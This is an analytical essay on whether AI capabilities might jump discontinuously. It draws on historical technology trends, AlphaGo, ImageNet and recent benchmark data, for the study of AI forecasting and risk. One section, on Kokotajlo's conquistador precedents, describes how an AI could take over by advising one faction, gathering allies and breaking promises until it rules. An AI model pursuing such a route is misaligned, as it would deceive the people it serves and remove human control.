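Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year afterward. The annual rise in the record temperature for superconductors went from 0.41 K to 5.7 K. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43.

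Grace concluded that anyone who sees a discontinuity should expect further fast progress, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. One reason for caution is that the method can report a discontinuity when progress has sped up without a sudden jump. Suppose a metric has been rising by one unit a year, speeds up to ten units a year, and sets its next record three years later. The gain of 30 units would have taken 30 years at the old rate but took three, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 27 years.

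Some jumps also led to long stagnation. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians had raised the height record from 62.5 to 146.5 meters, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The Great Eastern was so much bigger than anyone needed that its owners never filled its cargo holds.

### What Grace inferred about causes

In her 2020 update, Grace offered several explanations for the ten events, but treated them as leads to investigate. One of the more convincing was that some technologies must pass a threshold before they count toward a record. The intercontinental missile, like the first non-stop flight, counted toward the transatlantic speed record only once it had enough range to cross the ocean, and a missile can't travel that far without being extremely fast.

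A missile spends most of its flight without power, like a thrown ball. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile that takes off at 45 degrees and lands a distance d away must have a speed over the ground of about √(gd/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, the formula gives about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace estimated. The fastest planes in AI Impacts' transatlantic table flew at 288 knots in 1945, so the first missile to cross an ocean had to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace thought that someone tracking the range and speed of rockets could have predicted this jump, even though nothing in the transatlantic record suggested it.

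Other jumps seem to have depended on what people happened to want. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small shell and poor accuracy in return for the range. Its shells reached an altitude of about 42 kilometers. Engineers may have had the ability to build such a gun for some time but no reason to do it. Grace's only explanation for the size of the Great Eastern was that Brunel thought it would be a good idea.

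New scientific ideas contributed to at least three of the ten. Nuclear weapons followed the discovery of fission. Physicists had thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 K, until the new ceramics superconducted at higher temperatures. The designer of the George Washington Bridge relied on an unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck would help hold it steady, so he could make the deck far thinner for its length than usual.

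But scientific breakthroughs are a poor predictor of jumps. Grace estimated that the twentieth century had about 70 advances in basic science of this importance, and few of them seem to have caused a discontinuity. Jumps also did not become obviously more common as science advanced. Most of the jumps AI Impacts found came after 1800, but records are also much better for that period, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

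## How far technological history bears on AI

AI Impacts reasons from past technologies to AI in two steps. It first asks how likely a large jump would be without any specific knowledge of AGI, and judges this "quite low". It then asks whether AGI is different enough to change that answer. The first step requires knowing how often technologies jump and having a reason to think AI is like them, and people have challenged both.

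### A sample chosen for its jumps

AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. This share is at best a loose upper bound for other technologies, because the team went looking for jumps. An AI Impacts researcher explained in a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a 2020 essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, that the team had dropped the weaker candidates before it calculated the share.

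The bound is loose partly because the data probably leave out some jumps. AI Impacts studied some trends over fairly short periods and preferred metrics it could find records for. It may also have sometimes picked the wrong metric. Breech-loading rifles don't seem to have caused a jump in firing rate, since other guns could already fire about as fast, but AI Impacts accepts that they may have caused one in a related metric.

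Sempere complained that the test for robustness also excludes real jumps. Book prices fell steeply after the invention of the printing press, yet AI Impacts doesn't count this as a large, robust discontinuity, because the earlier price trend is ambiguous.

He had already encountered the selection problem in his own case studies. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he confirmed with two separate datasets that the Great Eastern was far longer than the ships before it. He also found four jumps in the time needed to travel around the world. The largest, in 1870, when travelers began to use liners and trains, equaled 740 or 1,986 years of progress, depending on the curve. Another, in 1586, equaled 203 or 240 years. His data are good only from 1870 to 1961, so he had more confidence in the smaller jump that aircraft caused in 1931.

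Someone had told Sempere about the Great Eastern because it was surprising, and he warned that a case found that way is weak evidence about base rates. He suggested working through a general list of technologies instead.

### Fifty technologies from a list

In 2020 he did roughly that. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had plausibly jumped and by how much. His answer was yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated the jump as big for 12 technologies (24% of the list), including aviation, aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

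This sample is much better than AI Impacts' for estimating a frequency, but the measurements are much worse. Sempere set no threshold in years, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. Readers disputed some of his examples in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, where he had posted the full table. One of the 12 big jumps is the MOSFET, the type of transistor in most modern computer chips, although he marked it only as a "maybe". A commenter cited data showing that computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

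Sempere guessed that a more thorough investigation would find a third of his 12 big jumps to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8%). AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on his list, which allows a rough check. He had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts found three large, robust discontinuities. If three-sevenths of his 12 big jumps held up, the share would be about 10%. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but about 10% is a more believable estimate than 32% for a technology that nobody chose for its jumps.

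The AI Impacts researcher pointed out that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. AI is also a broad field. Sempere went back to his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, though medium jumps were more common in the broad categories.

The chance of a jump near human-level AI is lower than the 10% chance that a technology jumps at some point in its history. Among technologies that did jump, Sempere found that the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He converted this into a rate of about 1% a year. Combined with the 10% chance that a technology jumps at all, that gives roughly a 1% chance in any particular decade.

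For AI he raised the figures to 30% and 2% a year, which would mean a 5% to 6% chance in a decade. He admitted that he hadn't done this in a principled way, and noted that the rates might apply only while humans do the research. That is a serious limitation, because the main argument for a jump near human level is that AI systems will take over the research at about that point.

### Ten years of progress in a fast field

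AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of past progress it equals, which makes it very hard for a fast-moving field to produce one. In an example from the comments on Sempere's essay, readers were discussing Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. One thought she had mostly assumed, rather than argued, that nobody would suddenly spend vastly more on AI, for instance through a secret effort like the Manhattan Project.

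Another replied that such a project, after running for five years in the United States, would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times the roughly $100 million that AI projects cost at the time. But on the existing trend, the computing power used in AI would have grown by the same factor in slightly under four years. By AI Impacts' definition, the increase wouldn't even be a moderate discontinuity.

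The reply was meant to establish that a large discontinuity in spending was infeasible, but it also shows a problem with using the base rate for AI. The Great Eastern had about six times the tonnage of the navy's largest ship, which counted as a 416-year jump. If the computing power behind AI models grows four- or fivefold each year, a new model would need one million to ten million times as much as the last one to be ten years ahead. A much smaller leap could give one company an enormous advantage, so the rarity of ten-year jumps is less reassuring for AI than it would be for shipbuilding.

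The same commenter thought forecasters should separate jumps in technology from jumps in spending. Several of AI Impacts' historical cases followed a sudden rise in spending. If a similar rise in AI spending is unlikely, then a jump in AI is less likely than the historical frequency suggests. This argument is reasonable as long as outsiders can see what governments and companies spend.

Another difficulty is that AI has no single metric. A jump in any strategically important ability could matter, even one that nobody had been measuring. If ten such abilities each had an independent 5% chance of jumping, the chance that at least one jumped would be about 40%. Abilities tend to improve together, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

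### Jumps and surprises

People care about discontinuities largely because they want to know how much warning they will get, and a trend line is an imperfect guide to that. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the figures for the George Washington Bridge. The record span for suspension bridges rose by an average of 3.8 meters a year from 1826 to 1929, and in 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters. But a bridge like that takes a long time to build, so someone who knew about the construction could have predicted the new record, even though it could not have been predicted from the old trend.

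Continuous progress can also come as a shock. One critic of Sempere's essay called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for thinking about AI risk, because with enough hindsight and variables a researcher can make anything look continuous. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without knowing what it would lead to. The critic asked whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar point about world output, which fits a single accelerating curve over the last 10,000 years even though the industrial revolution looks like an explosion when viewed over millennia.

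Sempere answered that he wasn't explaining jumps away. He counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast. Radar also badly hurt the German submarine fleet. His answer defends his own list, but the critic's point still applies to anyone who assumes that continuous progress is safe.

### Ships, bombs or brains

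Even knowing exactly how often past technologies advanced discontinuously would be of little use if AI is a different kind of thing. Astral Codex Ten used AI Impacts' ship data to make fun of bad reference points. In its parable, a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that a ship as wide as the moon could do so too. The scientist then extends the trend in ship sizes, which is real but irrelevant to space travel, to predict when ships will be that wide.

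AI forecasters nevertheless often start from reference classes. An Open Philanthropy report on when AGI might arrive takes an "outside view" that sets aside specific plans for building AGI. It relies only on the inputs to AI research, such as researchers and computing power, and on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. It uses the same style of reasoning as AI Impacts, but it estimates a date and doesn't depend on how often technologies advance in sudden jumps.

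*Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* contains the clearest debate about the right reference class. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah started with technologies like boats, buildings and bridges. If one in twenty had a sudden, large impact, he would start with a 5% chance that AI would too, and change it as he learned more. He compared this to a randomly generated claim that a woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The claim is unlikely at first, but becomes much more likely if she turns out to run a haunted house every Halloween.

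Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought people already knew enough about AGI to drop the general base rate from past technologies, just as someone in a bookstore doesn't worry that most stores sell no books. General intelligence had already transformed the world once, when humans appeared, so he thought the record of steam engines and telescopes should count for very little. He imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that entirely new physics would allow a bomb able to destroy a city. To work out whether the bomb might destroy the whole Earth, they would need to know how it worked, and the history of boat sizes wouldn't help them.

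Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to move away from 5%, but he saw no equivalent in AI. He didn't see why the human brain should be a different kind of thing from existing neural networks, and he thought AI reaching human level might be no more special than the first bridge to exceed ten meters.

Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that history could be informative even if ships and minds have nothing in common. It can show how rare great leaps of insight are, and their rarity makes it more likely that people will reach AGI without one. It can also show whether people tend to exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger replied that no one could learn from either fact how powerful the bomb was. He was right, but his reply concerns what AGI could do once people find it. AI Impacts' data are better suited to Ngo's first point,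 which is about how they will find it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons can also point toward gradual progress. A commenter noted that physicists had the theory before anyone built a bomb, so engineers could calculate the best design and came fairly close to it on their first attempt. By contrast, Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such engines could be. Early engines were extremely inefficient, and engineers improved them largely through trial and error. AI seems closer to steam, because developers can predict some results of adding computing power but have no theory from which to calculate the best design.

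Another commenter asked what evidence might have warned people about nuclear energy. Before anyone understood nuclear energy, physicists had calculated how long the Sun could have shone if gravitational collapse powered it. That time was too short to fit the geologists' evidence for the age of the Earth, so the Sun had to have another source of energy. Nobody has comparable evidence that the brain does something that larger neural networks can't. Without such evidence, the nuclear comparison shows that an enormous jump is possible but gives little reason to expect one.

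The rise of humans is the closest comparison to AI in subject matter, but it is a single case, and people disagree about what happened. Some think evolution stumbled on a core of general reasoning, while others think humans succeeded by accumulating culture. To decide which view is the better guide to AI, Jaan Tallinn suggested asking how long AI would keep depending on human culture. The general reasoning view would be the better guide if AI could quickly learn to work directly from physics, and the culture view if AI had to work within human society for at least a decade.

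Shah's approach is the more useful of the two for estimating a probability, because he gives a number and explains how evidence should change it. The number was only a rough starting point. He later called 24% a reasonable estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought other facts about AI lowered its chance to well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that he was wrong.

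### Conquest with a modest lead

AI Impacts said in a 2018 analysis that one group could arguably gain a decisive strategic advantage only through a large discontinuity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the project's discontinuity research, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a much smaller lead might be enough, citing three European commanders who defeated far larger powers in the early 1500s.

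Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized ports that let Portugal control much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

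Kokotajlo thought that better technology explained part of the Europeans' success, but he doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest, and so knew when to make alliances and when they could get away with breaking a promise. An AI that was somewhat more cunning than its opponents might therefore take over without any futuristic weapons. For example, it could advise one group of people in a conflict with another and gradually become the real ruler of the winning side.

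Kokotajlo developed the idea in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which responded to a simple model in which an AI must become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. The final attack on the Aztec capital fits this description well. Cortés had around 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish made up roughly 1% of the attacking force.

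The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs looks less like a victory by a tiny force because the Aztecs' enemies did most of the fighting, and they already had reasons to rebel. An AI would need to find people with similar grievances and persuade them that it was a useful ally.

The most common objection was that disease had destroyed the American empires. Matthew Barnett argued that a society that loses most of its people can hardly function, so its original size is a poor measure of its strength. Kokotajlo replied that even an empire 90% smaller would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that limit after reading three long history books.

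The limit still seems right for the two American cases, because smallpox swept through Mexico before the final attack and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Afonso's case avoids this problem, and his enemies had fairly similar technology, which makes it the closest match for a world with many competing AI systems. But he aimed only to hold important ports and never conquered the large empires around them.

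Kokotajlo's cases also have a selection problem, because he began with two famous successes. He did predict a third case before he found Afonso, which is some evidence for his argument. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he said that perhaps six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. There were no other empires on the scale of the Aztecs' or the Incas' for them to attack. He didn't know how many attempts had failed elsewhere. The three conquests show that a modest lead can be enough, but we can't tell how often it is without that number.

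In his December 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo also rejected economic output as a measure of takeoff. The conquests suggest one reason to agree with him. Comparing the wealth of the Aztec empire with that of Cortés's expedition in 1519 would not have shown who was about to win. If an AI could gain power mainly through alliances and good strategy, it might do so before the world economy completed the four-year doubling that Christiano expected to come first. Yudkowsky had also warned that growth could look normal until the end, but he expected a sudden leap in AI capability, which Kokotajlo's route to takeover doesn't require.

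## Whether milestones in AI were discontinuities

The history of AI is more direct evidence about future AI than the history of ships or conquests. AI Impacts measured progress in image recognition and chess, and in neither found a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The best-known candidate for a jump is AlphaGo, which isn't among AI Impacts' finished case studies, though enough ratings exist for a rough estimate. The same method can be applied to data from 2025 and 2026.

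### AlexNet and a two-year baseline

AlexNet was the neural network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest turned much of the field toward deep learning. In this annual contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows and fails if none is right. AlexNet got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every team in 2010 and 2011 had got at least 25% wrong.

According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet was three years ahead of the earlier trend in the error rate. AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line, since cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. It repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gave four years, and with 1 divided by the error rate, which gave six.

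The contest had taken place only twice before, so the past trend consists of one year's improvement, when the best error rate fell from 28.2% to about 25.8%. Chance variation in one result could greatly change a trend that short. If the best team of 2011 had got 26.6% wrong, AlexNet's jump would have equaled ten years of progress instead of six, and it would count as a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts also called the shape of the trend "entirely ambiguous", since many different curves fit two points.

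AlexNet cut the error rate by about four times as many percentage points as the previous year's winner had, but the two earlier contests are too few to establish whether that previous year was typical. A similar contest, Pascal VOC, had been running since 2005 and might provide a longer baseline, though scores on different sets of images are hard to combine.

The best error rate fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011 and by 36% the next year, with AlexNet. It then fell by an average of 35% a year until 2015, when a network reached 4.5%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). AlexNet therefore looks like the start of a much faster trend, and it stands out mainly because progress before it was slow.

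### Chess

Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, which is also used for human players. As *performance trends in ai* (2017) explains, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much as the opponent. If a program gains the same number of rating points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year.

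AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the trend in the best year-end rating as linear and finds no jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The only jump that stands out, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. That year, the Swedish association that compiles the ratings moved some programs to a faster computer, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists jumped at around the same time without changing their hardware, so the program was clearly a real advance. The Swedish jump exceeded the others by roughly the 120 points that the average program on that list gained at the time, so the faster computer probably explains the difference.

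This trend doesn't include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM built the machine for the purpose, so a list of programs on standard hardware can't show how far ahead it was. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that programs on the Swedish list didn't pass the highest human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 and Kasparov stood at 2,851. Deep Blue may have been up to nine years ahead of ordinary computers, although winning one short match doesn't establish that it was stronger than Kasparov overall.

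### AlphaGo

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". The following March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, four games to one. The essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that in six months Go programs had gone from never having won a game against a professional to defeating a champion.

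DeepMind (2017) rated Crazy Stone, an earlier program, at about 1,900 on its Elo scale. *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a discussion on a Go forum, lists DeepMind's ratings for the versions of AlphaGo, two of which are named after the players they beat. Those players, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, were at about 3,000 and 3,600 on the same scale.

| Program | Date | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
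| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 |

These ratings imply that AlphaGo's expected score against Lee Sedol rose from 7% to 69% in five months.

The first AlphaGo was 1,244 points above Crazy Stone. Assuming about a year separated the two, this was a ten-year jump only if Go programs had previously been gaining less than about 113 points a year. The earlier rate is hard to establish because early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no reliable ratings.

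In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the ranks of Go programs and predicted that they would surpass people in four years. This was one year too early, so AlphaGo was slightly late on his trend. But progress slowed after 2011, and a forecast made in 2014 would probably have been for a later date. Miles Brundage, who researches AI policy and forecasting, reviewed this history in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* on the eve of the match against Lee Sedol. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but he doubted that it had surprised all the experts. The designer of the Go program Crazy Stone had expected to wait another decade, but in 2015 the game researcher Michael Bowling had told Brundage it would take five years at most.

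Much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. DeepMind had tested versions of many sizes. The smallest ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two leading programs. The largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. The extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. The smallest version was about 300 points above Crazy Stone, which would be a ten-year jump only if earlier programs had been improving by less than about 27 points a year.

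This adjustment may go too far. Crazy Stone used no graphics processors, and nobody knows how much it would have gained from a cluster like AlphaGo's. The ability to use so much hardware well was probably part of AlphaGo's advance. But the hardware didn't push AlphaGo over a sudden threshold. *performance trends in ai* notes that each multiplication of the hardware added only a roughly constant number of Elo points, or fewer.

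DeepMind also put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program, Darkforest, had one or two. Darkforest climbed two or three ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached a higher rank than Darkforest in January 2016. Both improvements reportedly came from neural networks, so progress in computer Go was already speeding up before AlphaGo's victory became public.

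Brundage then made his own forecast by extrapolating the relationship between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time that AlphaGo would have against Lee Sedol. He found that the extra computation might raise its rating to about 3,500, near Lee's level. The version that played Lee was rated 3,739. DeepMind had improved the software in the meantime, so the result doesn't show how much the extra time contributed, but his forecast was more accurate than the intuition that victory was a decade away.

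The best Go play by any machine probably jumped by several years' worth of progress in 2015, and perhaps by more than ten years' worth. Adjusted for hardware and effort, the jump was much smaller. The unadjusted jump is the relevant one for anyone worried about one group suddenly taking the lead, because a rich company can decide at any time to spend heavily on a neglected problem. The unadjusted jump is less relevant to the crowded fields that Christiano had in mind.

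### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, without records of human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it surpassed AlphaGo Master. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that this supported his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson about a very rapid intelligence explosion, or "foom".

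Yudkowsky argued that a simple program had surpassed all the skill at Go that people had accumulated, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else, contrary to what Hanson's view implied. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he thought, either Google had special chips that others couldn't get or DeepMind was unusually skilled at using published ideas, or both. He also stressed how quickly the program had improved.

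Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes another argument by Yudkowsky, that the original AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. He took this as support for his view that a precursor with most of the necessary ideas can still be much weaker than its successor.

According to Issawiki's summary, Hanson's answer doesn't depend on whether Go ability jumped. He regarded Go as a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do many things well. On this view, one program's success with a simple method is weak evidence about how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. That seems right about Go alone, though language models have since provided better evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

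Brundage's explanation for the first AlphaGo doesn't work as well for its successors. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each ran on four of Google's specialized chips and used far less power than the first version. Both were still much stronger, so better algorithms must account for a good part of the gain.

Oddly, AlphaGo Zero was not a jump by AI Impacts' method. From October 2015 to May 2017, the record rose by 1,714 points, or about 1,080 a year. AlphaGo Zero arrived five months later and added 327 points, less than four months of progress at that rate. Against a trend of 100 points a year from Crazy Stone onward, it would have been about 30 years early. Once a field has moved quickly for a year or two, the method treats that pace as the baseline, so further gains at the same pace don't count as jumps.

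The three days of training don't measure how quickly the field advanced, because DeepMind's staff had spent years developing the methods. Two questions on Issawiki are how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. If the company discarded a series of steadily improving programs, the progress would have looked sudden only to outsiders.

AlphaZero, a later program that also played chess and shogi, won 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which put AlphaZero's rating at about 4,500. AlphaGo Master and the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero both had higher ratings. In chess, AlphaZero's rating was just under 3,500 in 2017, while the best program on the Swedish list reached 3,529 in 2019, though ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable. AlphaZero did not jump far ahead in Go, and the chess ratings do not indicate a ten-year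 lead. If AlphaZero was a discontinuity, it was in the ability of a single system to learn several games, for which there is no earlier series.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

A sudden jump would matter most near human level, so AI Impacts also studied how long AI took to go from beginner level to the level of the best people. AI Impacts wrote *The range of human intelligence* in response to diagrams, including one that Yudkowsky defended, that place a "village idiot" and Einstein close together on a scale from simple animals to superintelligence. If people are that close together, AI might cross the human range in very little time. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, answered that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed Kasparov.

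AI Impacts later dated the crossing for several other tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

A sixth task, detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal images, doesn't fit the table because the first automated systems were already close to expert level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says automated systems still took around ten years to reach that level.

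Many of these dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. Chinook never beat him. The StarCraft date comes from DeepMind's AlphaStar beating a strong professional. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) cautioned that this win doesn't make AlphaStar better than every human, and that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

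The ImageNet figure is the least reliable. AI Impacts set the beginner level by having five people try the task, and they labeled between 74% and 89% of the images correctly. The skilled level came from only two annotators who had studied the categories, and the better one had an error rate of 5.1%. Hardly anyone labels photographs competitively, so the best possible human score could be much higher, and AI might have taken longer than three years to reach it.

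The crossing times get shorter down the table, but this doesn't establish that AI was crossing the human range faster over time. StarCraft came out in 1998 and AI Impacts wrote these pages in 2020, so a finished crossing for that game couldn't have taken more than 22 years. A crossing that began recently and needed forty years would still be unfinished, and so missing from the table.

A long crossing can also include a sudden leap. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the crossing at more than 30 years, but programs spent nearly all of that time at amateur level. They went from beating a professional to beating the top-ranked player in under two years, so the average speed over the three decades would have been a very poor guide to progress at the end.

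Brundage drew almost the opposite lesson from the same game. Hardware alone could take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, which suggested to him that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range. He thought that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, better computers might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one step. He also found that AI was roughly comparable to people at Atari games only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, its average score across games was about 600% of the human benchmark.

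These findings are compatible. Small teams using slowly improving computers took decades to cross the human range in board games, but a large laboratory could cross it in a single project. Large laboratories now do most of the leading work in AI, so the decades in the table probably overstate how long a new ability would stay within the human range.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose record rose from 162 in April 2026 to 167 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, estimates that the trend since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about 0.36 years. About 0.42 years had passed, so the jump ahead of the trend was roughly zero.

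The result doesn't depend much on the baseline. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the record has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The older rate was therefore around 8 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. Extrapolating from that score at the older rate, and ignoring every model between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, would make Astra about 1.3 years early. But an index that combines many tests can hide a jump in one ability if the others improve at their usual pace.

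Progress on a single test can look very different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

The method can't be applied to the July result, because only the March scores came before it. The September result has two earlier dates to compare against, as AlexNet did. The record rose by about 89 percentage points a year between March and July. At that rate, the next 32.5 points would have taken about four months, but they took six weeks, a jump of about three months. However, a straight line is a poor model for percentage scores, which can't exceed 100%. If the trend is instead fitted to the logarithm of the odds of success, a common way to handle this limit, the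 September result is almost exactly on trend.

The dramatic part of the rise, from 0.5% to 30.2%, is therefore counted as part of the baseline. If AI's score had instead risen gradually from zero to 0.5% over the three years before March 2026, July's score would have been about 178 years early, an enormous discontinuity. Nobody measured AI's performance over those three years, so neither result shows how unusual the rise was.

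The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The 62.7% is the fair score to compare with those of earlier models. Comparing the 99.9% with July's score would have more than doubled the apparent gain.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to useful work. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

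The last of these steps, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, multiplied the horizon by about 3.4 in six months. METR found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. On that trend, Claude Opus 4.6 was about a month late. If horizons double every four months, as several later estimates suggest, it was about a month early. Even on METR's slower trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, it was only about five months early. METR lowered some recent values by up to 20% in March 2026, but that would change these results by only a month or two.

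This test can't reliably measure the newest models. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test might not distinguish a model that could do 100-hour tasks from one that could do 20-hour tasks, so the absence of a visible jump in 2026 is weak evidence that none happened.

### Ten-year jumps on current AI metrics

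If a metric doubles every four months, it doubles 30 times in ten years and grows by a factor of about a billion. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so a moderate discontinuity would require a model that could complete tasks that take one person more than six million working years. With a doubling time of 89 days, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about two trillion.

Other metrics give equally odd results. On Epoch's index, a ten-year jump would mean gaining 140 points at once, while the rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41 points. On ARC-AGI-3, ten years of progress at the pace between March and July would be about 890 percentage points, so a ten-year jump is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%.

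A model only one year ahead of a four-month doubling trend would be three doublings ahead. If the trend predicted a time horizon of 12 hours, the model's would be 96 hours, or twelve working days. AI Impacts would not count this as even a moderate discontinuity.

Measuring steps in years lets researchers compare explosives with ships, but for fast-moving AI metrics they need a second measure, such as the number of doublings in a step or its size relative to the usual step between records. AI Impacts did something similar with chess when it singled out the four-year jump of 2008 because progress had otherwise been regular.

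The lack of a ten-year jump in chess is more informative than the lack of one in recent AI. Chess programs have gained about 47 Elo points a year since 2006, so a ten-year jump at that pace would be roughly 500 points. AlphaGo gained 595 in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, which shows that a gain of that size was possible in a board game, yet there is none in the chess ratings from 1984 to 2018. In METR's data, however, a new model could improve enough to do months of skilled work unaided and still fall well short of a ten-year jump.

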